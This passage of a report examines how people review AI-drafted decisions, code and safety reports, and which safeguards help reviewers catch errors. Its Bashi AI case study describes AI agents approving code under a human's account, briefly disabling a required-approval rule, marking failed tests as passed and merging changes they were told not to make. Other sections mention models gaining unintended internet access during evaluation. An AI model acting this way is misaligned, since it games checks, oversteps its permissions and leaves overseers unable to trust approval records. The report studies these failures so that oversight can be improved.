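Acceptance has been far higher where software proposed a decision and disagreeing with it meant extra work. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) described a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds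 on each.

Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it, so the timing is clear evidence of rubber-stamping, though it does not show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna said the system was simple matching software used to speed up payment for routine procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care because the patients had already been treated, but a refused patient could still face the bill.

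From 2014, software in Polish employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100. This override rate does not show whether staff made too few changes, because it does not measure how often the software was wrong.

Both systems produced a decision rather than a written draft. Axon's Draft One, which American police forces use, is closer to the AI drafts that doctors edit. It writes a police report from an officer's body-camera audio, and the officer edits and signs it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that the program did not keep its original draft. Without the draft, nobody can calculate even an adoption rate, and a defence lawyer can't find out whether the officer or the software wrote a disputed sentence.

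### Code that AI writes and people approve

Programmers leave much better records. Someone who wants to change shared software submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and discuss. A reviewer approves it or asks for corrections, and somebody then merges it into the main version. Sites such as GitHub store every step with a time and an account name.

AI now writes a great deal of this code, especially at the companies that make the models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, October 2026). The company also reports merging over 30,000 changes a day, according to *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026). Spending five minutes on each would take more than 300 people working eight-hour days. Anthropic says its engineers review the intent of a change instead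 of every line.

Studies of many projects disagree about how often people review AI-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in an average project, 34.5% of pull requests by AI agents were merged with no human review, compared with 30.5% of those by people. On these figures, unreviewed merging is common, but only slightly more common for agents' changes than for people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71% of agents' pull requests, but most of these had been reviewed only by other AI agents.

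| Who reviewed it, where there was a review | Pull requests by AI agents | Pull requests by people |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 58% | 53% |
| People and AI agents | 34% | 22% |
| People only | 8% | 25% |

By these figures, people left a recorded review on only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. The gap between the two studies may be partly due to method, because averaging over projects gives a small, careful project the same weight as a huge one. People can also read a change without commenting, so the share that somebody looked at is probably higher than 30%. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent, and the people who wrote them may or may not have read the code closely first.

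Independent reviews are even harder to count, because the count depends on whether an AI agent is treated as an author or a tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that a programmer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is a second reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent counts as a tool. Independent review has become more common if agents are counted as authors, and has fallen sharply if they are counted as tools. Counting the agent as the author seems too generous, because the programmer chose the task and wants it finished.

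*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that projects accept AI agents' pull requests less often than people's. This held for Claude Code even when researchers compared its pull requests with human work from the same authors and projects. But in one of those studies, most of the rejected pull requests closed without any comments on lines of code. Many rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it duplicated another, or it failed tests, so neither a rejection nor an approval proves that a reviewer read the code carefully.

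Merge speed is also ambiguous. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds a difference that is consistent but negligible overall. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a split between changes that merge instantly and changes that fail repeatedly. An instant merge could be a rubber stamp or a typo fix that needed only a glance.

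In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Most did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They wanted the change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automated tests and a person who would take responsibility for it afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but the survey recorded only what people said they would do. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That is better evidence of effort, although it covers only changes that somebody chose to discuss.

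### When the reviewer's account belongs to an AI as well

All these studies assume that an approval from a person's account came from that person. This was often untrue at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that builds credit-analysis software. Manji was its technical lead and could compare GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the AI agents' work. The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and he linked 657 of them (84%) to AI agents.

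The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to prove that somebody other than the author had approved every change. From 3 October, GitHub enforced this rule on the main version of the software. All 263 changes merged there in the next two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, had such an approval and had passed the required test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account, and GitHub displayed it as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried marks of AI authorship.

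Manji had made some of these decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which, so even he can't say how many of the 71 approvals in his name were rubber-stamped. By mid-October, 43 of the changes were in the live product.

The agents could also bypass the rule before the company tightened it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Two days later, another script marked four changes as having passed the required test, although three had failed and the test had not started on the fourth. An earlier agent merged two pull requests despite being told to do research and take no action. At Bashi AI, agents could use Manji's account both to approve a colleague's change and to suspend the approval requirement, which violates the assumption in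 inspection games that the drafter cannot control the inspection.

One of the two other engineers approved each of the other 192 changes, and some of those approvals also relied on AI. One engineer said that AI agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4. A person who works from an AI's draft review of another AI's code will tend to miss whatever the reviewing AI missed.

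Both engineers said their reviews made a difference when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed the automated check. Reading only the change added little, just as reading only the proposed order would not have exposed the invented cases in Georgia.

The approval button also did not record conditions. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as plain approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix.

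Reviewers asked for corrections on 3% of pull requests before the company began enforcing the rule and 5% after. Nobody knows how many they should have sent back. The evidence comes from one small company, Bashi AI, where Manji was studying his own team. Still, his findings reflect poorly on him, and they show how an approval record can be complete and accurate except about who made the decision.

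### Safety reports that AI developers write about their own models

Some AI developers publish reports on whether their own models could cause a catastrophe. The developer collects the evidence, writes the argument and states the level of risk, much as a manufacturer might summarise its own safety studies. One such report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), lists reviews of pull requests among the measures that could block a harmful action by a model working inside the company. How much protection these reviews give depends on who or what does them.

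The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, whereas Anthropic had rated it very low in February. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts in ways a reasonable and fully informed person would find clearly objectionable.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

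The reason a model is judged safe determines how long that conclusion will last. Good safeguards may also contain the next model, but if a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do harm, every improvement weakens the argument. Signing off on the "low" rating without comment would have hidden this disagreement about the reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence they saw, but not whether Anthropic had left something out. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz gives similar evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noting that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006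 times during an evaluation, and that the company found out only when it searched its records after incidents at OpenAI.

METR also had no power to approve or reject anything, and Anthropic had published the report nine weeks earlier. Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. But because Anthropic had a veto, readers can't be sure that a harsher review would have been published.

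The terms have varied a good deal from one piece of METR's work to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| September: summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mostly Anthropic's benchmark scores, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests of METR's own | Edit it before METR signed off |
| October: review of the misalignment section | The internal version of the report | Redact it or veto publication |
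| November: review of the section on automated research, with a wider assessment | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

In September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's publication. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of its page, so readers can at least allow for it. The evidence also came mainly from Anthropic, much as an auditor's evidence may come from schedules prepared by the client.

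METR saw far more evidence in November, but its readers did not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

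METR's agreement is more reassuring than that of a reviewer who adopts every draft, because METR has sometimes disagreed. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

### Whether AI writes the safety reports too

Anthropic's documents show that AI has reviewed a safety report, but not that it has drafted one. The company's first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), lists four human authors and two internal reviewers. A model may still have helped, since people often use one without listing it as an author. METR, an outside organization, checked the same report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and saw drafts both with and without the redactions.

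The August 2026 report contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model took 24 minutes. The model wrote that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and that the section it reviewed was candid and largely faithful to the evidence.

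The AI reviewer also found faults. It wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. It objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. In experiments, AI reviewers have been poor at noticing omissions. This one probably did better because it could compare the draft with the company's own files, which METR could not do in October.

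Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report with the criticisms included, so the review informed readers but did not correct the draft. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can now demand an outside review of these reports, but it had not asked for one.

One of these reports, from February, has a known serious error. It overlooked a source of risk, the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but the filters did not run on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges, found no clearly concerning misuse, and raised its rating of the risk as of February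 from very low to low.

The February report left out the part of the business where this problem lay, so no reviewer could have found it by reading the report. Somebody had to compare the document with what was happening inside the company, as with Boeing's undocumented software change. Anthropic did so itself, months after publication, and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

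## Trials of safeguards: what has made reviewers catch more

Checking a document against what is happening takes time, and many reviewers have little time or little reason to do it. To help them catch more errors, an organisation can change who pays them, when they see the draft, what they do before approving it and who else looks at it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective human oversight of AI, and most of the relevant trials used documents written by people.

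### Changing who picks, pays and checks the reviewer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who reports high readings may lose the client. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That is less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them.

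Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. Working with the regulator, they randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
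- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Back-checks at plants under the old rules showed how unreliable the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with only 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

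The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors under the new rules reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so an accurate report threatened them much more than it threatened a plant slightly over the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also contributed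 to the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules received all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably fail alone. An auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't assigned at random.

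The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else may have changed at the same time. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

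Random back-checks can deter cheating even when they leave most readings unchecked. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, a team that invented readings at 15 plants, the most it could audit in a year, would have about a 4% chance of avoiding back-checks altogether.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. J-PAL reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

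The auditors in Gujarat had a reason to underreport pollution, so the trial is strong evidence about reviewers who benefit from approving. It is weaker evidence about reviewers who try to find errors and fail, because a doctor who doesn't recognise the signs of a blood clot will miss them no matter who pays. The trial also did not involve AI. Back-checks would be the easiest part to transfer, since a hospital could ask a second doctor to re-review a random sample of the AI-drafted replies its staff had approved.

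### Judging before seeing the draft

Auditors who estimated a company's profit before seeing the client's figure found a planted error more often than those who saw the figure first (54% against 13%). Estimating first can help only if reviewers rely on their own estimate when it conflicts with the draft.

*The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership* (Holmstrom, 2021) tested whether auditors judge management's figure differently when they can see how an independent estimate was calculated, and when they choose one of its inputs themselves. Senior auditors from two of the Big Four firms checked how much a company had set aside for warranty claims. All of them had an independent estimate that was materially higher than management's. For some, it came from a predictive model that showed only its inputs and its answer, and for others from a spreadsheet with a visible calculation.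 Some auditors also chose an important input themselves, while the rest used one their team had chosen. They then judged how likely it was that management had misstated the figure.

Neither the opacity of the estimate nor the chance to choose an input had an overall effect on how much auditors relied on it. Among auditors with more experience of this kind of task, those who were given an opaque estimate and had no part in producing it relied on it least. Letting them choose an input removed this reluctance. Holmstrom analyzed the experienced auditors separately only after the main comparison had found no effect, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on this result.

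If the result holds, experienced reviewers in offices that use AI to produce a second opinion may ignore an unexplained figure that contradicts the draft, even when the figure is right. Letting reviewers set some of the assumptions behind the figure would be an easy remedy, but it could also make them too attached to a bad estimate. The experiment did not test for this because every auditor's estimate pointed to a real problem.

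The main drawback of judging first is that the reviewer does part of the drafter's work. Estimating one figure may take a few minutes, but a judge who writes a whole ruling before opening the proposed order saves no time. A reviewer could instead write down only the main conclusion first. For example, a doctor could note the likely diagnosis and its urgency before opening an AI-drafted reply. The experiments with auditors make this shorter version look promising, but they did not test it.

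Another simple step is to leave the reviewer's own forms blank. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes an experiment with audit staff that replicated earlier findings that working papers already filled in from the previous year make auditors less accurate at assessing risk. A reviewer who starts with last year's answer has to notice a reason to change it, much as the radiologists did with a template that described every organ as normal.

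### Prompts to deliberate

A prompt can also encourage reviewers to weigh the evidence before deciding. Griffith and colleagues found in an experiment on mindsets that such a prompt helped auditors identify unreasonable estimates. The auditors were better at finding contradictory information in different parts of the audit and taking it into account, rather than simply working harder. This is useful against a slanted draft, because each of its statements may look reasonable on its own.

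*A Study of Auditors' Professional Skepticism* partly supports this finding. Participants with a deliberative mindset were more likely to correctly answer questions about information that the case mentioned only in passing. This suggests they noticed more, but someone can notice a problem and still approve the estimate.

Researchers have tried similar prompts with AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong over-relied on the AI significantly less than users who saw a standard explanation of the suggestion. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so staff may look for ways around them. If a prompt appears before every draft, staff could also start clicking through it without thinking.

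In *Counting the Bandages*, researchers falsely told an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that errors were rare, and it looked up fewer facts. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified did not help. The model still made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it was given the true error rate, and the share of faulty drafts it missed was 17.5 percentage points higher. A general instruction to be sceptical may have little effect if the reviewer still believes that errors are rare.

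### Checklists

A checklist takes little effort and gives reviewers a record of what they checked, but it can also make them more willing to approve things that are not on the list.

van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, gave 55 auditors from a Big Four firm in the Netherlands two cases about a fictional company. In one, the company used an aggressive method to reduce its profit by writing down a patent. In the other, it used an aggressive method to increase its profit from a construction contract. Some auditors first went through a real checklist of the facts a company must disclose about such items. The company had disclosed everything that applied, but the checklist did not ask whether its accounting methods were appropriate.

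Auditors who used the checklist gave the patent write-down an average of 6.22 on an eleven-point scale of acceptability, compared with 4.21 from those who didn't. The averages for the construction contract were 5.78 and 4.21. The checklist had a larger effect when auditors believed the company's managers had hired them than when they believed an independent audit committee had. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that a completed checklist gives auditors a reason to reach the conclusion their client wants.

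The checklist made auditors more accepting, but the experiment does not show that they were wrong, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous and neither method clearly broke the accounting rules. Still, auditors should not think much better of an accounting choice because the company has disclosed it.

Earlier studies that van Rinsum and colleagues review had mixed results. In one study, auditors who used a questionnaire about a company's controls found more weaknesses. In two others, auditors with a standard list of warning signs were worse at identifying fraud. A list may help a reviewer find the problems its author expected while drawing attention away from the rest, which would do more harm than good when someone is trying to hide a fraud.

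A checklist for AI-drafted court orders could ask whether every cited case exists and supports the point it is cited for. This would have exposed the invented cases in *Payne*. But a judge who had ticked every box might look less closely for missing precedent, an error that also appeared in *Henry County*. The checklist would be safer if it ended with a question about the whole draft, such as what the losing side would say is missing, though these experiments did not test this proposal.

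### Seeded errors

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Planting known errors in drafts makes errors less rare and lets an organisation measure each reviewer's miss rate.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among shapes that looked like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Each student did one round of ordinary displays and another with 50 extra displays mixed in or inserted halfway through. The extra displays contained a T much more often, and students got feedback after each one. With the extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display did not contain a T.

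In later experiments, students who searched for either a T or an O improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that planting targets drew the students' attention to similar shapes without making them inspect more items overall. By the same logic, a hospital that planted only misspelled drug names might train its doctors to find misspellings without helping them catch missed emergencies.

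The planted targets seem to have worked by making the students expect more targets, and feedback alone did not explain the benefit. Similarly, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* looked up more facts when told, truthfully, that errors were common.

Becker and colleagues report that several other remedies for the same problem have failed. Showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Making them wait before they could answer did not solve the problem either, which is a reason to doubt that disabling an "approve" button for 30 seconds would help much.

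Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of a small share of passengers' bags, then shows security officers whether they caught them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that seeing threats more often and getting this feedback might both improve detection.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. About 100 planted images per officer were enough for a reasonably reliable score, as long as the images were not too easy. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure a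 reviewer's performance, but not that they improve it, because the study did not compare officers who saw planted images with officers who saw none.

A similar measurement would take longer in many offices. If a doctor reviews 20 AI-drafted replies a day and 3% contain a seeded error, the doctor would need about 167 working days to review 100 seeded errors. If the doctor caught 70 of them, the true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 60% and 78%.

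Researchers have seeded AI drafts with errors to measure how often physicians and radiologists catch them, but those experiments did not test whether regular seeding helps reviewers catch the AI's own mistakes. A hospital would have to keep planted errors from reaching patients. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers who caught a planted image had to inspect the same bag again without it. Software for AI drafts could hold back every seeded reply, whether or not the doctor noticed the error, and show the doctor a correct version before anything was sent.

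### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 70% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same 49% of errors (0.7 × 0.7). Adding the second reviewer would therefore raise the share caught from 30% to 51%, at roughly twice the cost.

Two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are harder for everyone. If half the errors were easy, with each reviewer missing 40% of them, and the other half were invisible to anyone with the same training, each reviewer would miss 70% overall and the two together would miss 58%. A third reviewer would reduce this only to 53%, compared with 34% if all three reviewers' mistakes were independent. Someone with different training or access to different records could be more useful than another colleague with the same training.

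Reviewers may also relax if they know that somebody else will check the draft. If two reviewers each miss 84% of errors instead of 70%, together they will miss about 71% even if their mistakes are independent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. An office can reduce this risk by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second and by not telling reviewers which drafts will get a second reading.

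Experimental evidence is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it did not. In radiology, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading as expensive and imperfect, with experienced radiologists missing up to 10% of subtle errors that matter to patients.

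### AI critics, debates and rival drafts

A second AI system costs much less than a second professional. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an early test by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 searched 200 radiology reports for planted errors. It caught 82.7%, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior doctors. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds and $0.03 per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds and $0.42. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its accuracy matters less here than the difference in cost.

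More recent tests have found large differences between AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested them on scientific papers planted with several types of error. The best reviewers caught 82% of one type, general issues, in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine-learning papers. Two reviewers built for machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors planted in that field. Readers therefore learn very little from a label saying that an AI has checked a document unless they also know which system checked it and how well it catches planted errors.

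False alarms matter too, because someone has to read them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate sample of 60 papers, it flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 (83%). The other 53 were false alarms, slightly less than one per paper, which most reviewers could tolerate.

Combining several systems can help because, as Litvak found, their catches overlap only partly. But pooling also adds up their false alarms and costs.

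A critic's objection improves the final document only if the human reviewer acts on it. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 70% of errors, and an AI critic independently finds 60%. If the reviewer corrected everything the critic found, the miss rate would fall to 28%. In *CARE*, however, clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences that software had flagged. If the reviewer acted on the same share of the critic's valid objections, the miss rate would be about 46%. These rates come from different tasks, so the calculation only illustrates how much the reviewer's response matters.

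In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tested LLM critics on AI-written code. Their critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In that experiment, the humans' main contribution was to filter out the critic's false alarms, which is useful but differs from the independent check that a human signature seems to imply.

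Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let language models read a story and debate a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

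In an earlier experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people a hard passage with written arguments for two of the possible answers. These readers did no better than people who saw only the passage, possibly because they could check the passage themselves and so learned less from the arguments. Reviewers of AI drafts can often open the source too. Khan's judges also had the advantage of knowing that exactly one of two answers was right, whereas a reviewer, such as a doctor reading an AI reply, does not know whether the draft contains any mistake.

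Rival drafts written by people are sound in theory, since each side has a reason to expose what the other leaves out, but they do not always help. Texas law required both sides to file proposed findings, and Harris County judges still adopted every prosecution finding in 96% of the contested sets. Neither a rival draft nor an AI critic's output makes a difference if the reviewer does not read it.

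### Drafts that can be checked without trusting the author

A drafter can also spare the reviewer some searching by linking each claim to its source. Law students missed fewer defects in debt-collection files when they used an assistant that quoted the relevant passages, although the numbers were small.

Reviewers still have to open the source and read it, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the point, as happened with *Hamm v. State* in the Payne order. The link should also go to a copy that the drafter does not control.

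Links do little to help reviewers catch omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find a precedent missing from an AI draft is to redo the work, so reviewing the draft cannot be enough "even in principle". This seems slightly too strong, because a lawyer who knows the field may notice that a famous case is missing, or an opponent's brief may cite it. But a reviewer with neither that knowledge nor an opposing brief has to repeat at least some of the research.

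Software can sometimes compare a draft with its source. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 898 reports that a commercial program had flagged for confusing left and right. Only 36% of the flags were correct. An AI tool called ATARI judged the reports correctly 97.4% of the time from the text alone and 98.3% when it also had the images. The images made a difference in only about eight reports, but those reports may have been internally consistent and still wrong, which no one could discover from the text.

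Machine-checked proofs are the most complete version of this idea. The author writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. Because the program rejects any invalid step, the reviewer does not have to follow the proof or trust its author, who could be a famous mathematician or an AI that often makes mistakes. The same method can prove that software meets a formal specification.

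A person must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list also satisfies that statement, and the checker would accept its proof as valid. To rule out that program, the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input.

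Details of the formal language can also mislead a reader. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A statement that looks like ordinary arithmetic may therefore mean something else. The reviewer also has to check which assumptions the proof relies on, since an author could assume what needed proving. Lean can list these assumptions automatically.

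With machine checking, the reviewer reads only the statement and definitions, which may fill a page, instead of a proof that may run to thousands of lines. If an AI also wrote the statement, the reviewer can still rubber-stamp that page like any other AI draft. An organisation could measure this risk by planting subtle errors in formal statements, such as the missing condition about names, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

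Most drafts cannot be formally proved correct. No program can prove that a reply to a patient is good advice or that a witness was honest. Software can still check parts of these drafts, including arithmetic, dates, quotations and whether a cited case exists. This leaves the reviewer more time for judgment, as long as they do not treat a clean result as approval of the rest.

### How strong the evidence is

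The table ranks the safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they help reviewers, with null and harmful results at the bottom. Trials in real work count for more than short experiments, which count for more than theory.

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Result | Main cost or limit | Tested on AI drafts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, back-checks and accuracy bonus | Two-year randomised trial with 473 plants (Duflo and colleagues) | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | About $1,300 per plant; effects of the parts unknown | No |
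| Judging before seeing the draft | Experiment with 59 auditors (Pike and colleagues); conflicting evidence on timing | 54% found the error, against 13% | Repeats part of the drafter's work | No |
| Seeded errors | Laboratory searches (Becker and colleagues); airport records (Buser and colleagues) | More rare targets found in the laboratory; valid measurement at the airport | Must resemble real errors and never reach the user | Only to measure reviewers |
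| AI critics | Tests with planted errors; McAleese and colleagues on code | In one comparison, the worst caught under 3% of all errors and the best caught 84% of one type | False alarms; weak on omissions | Yes, for code |
| AI advice with quoted sources | Experiment with 66 law students (Worledge and colleagues) | 16% of defects missed, against 25% | Few defects; links don't reveal omissions | AI advice, not full drafts |
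| Prompts to deliberate | Experiment with auditors (Griffith and colleagues); partial support later | Better at identifying unreasonable estimates | Stricter versions frustrate users | AI suggestions, not full drafts |
| AI debate | Reading experiments (Khan and colleagues; Parrish and colleagues) | Large benefit in one, none in the other | Judges chose between set answers | No |
| Second human reviewer | Laboratory searches cited by Becker and colleagues | Mixed | Roughly double the cost; shared blind spots | No |
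| Machine-checked proof | Logic, not a trial of reviewers | Excludes invalid steps | Person must confirm the statement; few documents qualify | Reviewers' accuracy on statements untested here |
| Rival drafts | Theory; Harris County records (Steiker and colleagues) | Judges adopted all prosecution findings in 96% of sets | Useless if unread | No |
| Forced delay before answering | Laboratory search cited by Becker and colleagues | Did not remove the extra misses | Wastes time | No |
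| Warning an AI reviewer not to trust a track record | Experiment with one model (*Counting the Bandages*) | No help | Almost free | Yes |
| Disclosure checklist | Experiment with 55 auditors (van Rinsum and colleagues) | Auditors more accepting of aggressive accounting | May distract from problems not on the list | No |

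## Rules that demand real review, and what followed from them

Most of these safeguards help only if a reviewer uses them, so courts and lawmakers have tried to require real review. But a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer followed such a rule, so the rule needs a way to detect breaches and a penalty for them. Many of the rules now in force lack one or both.

### Why appeal courts usually let copied decisions stand

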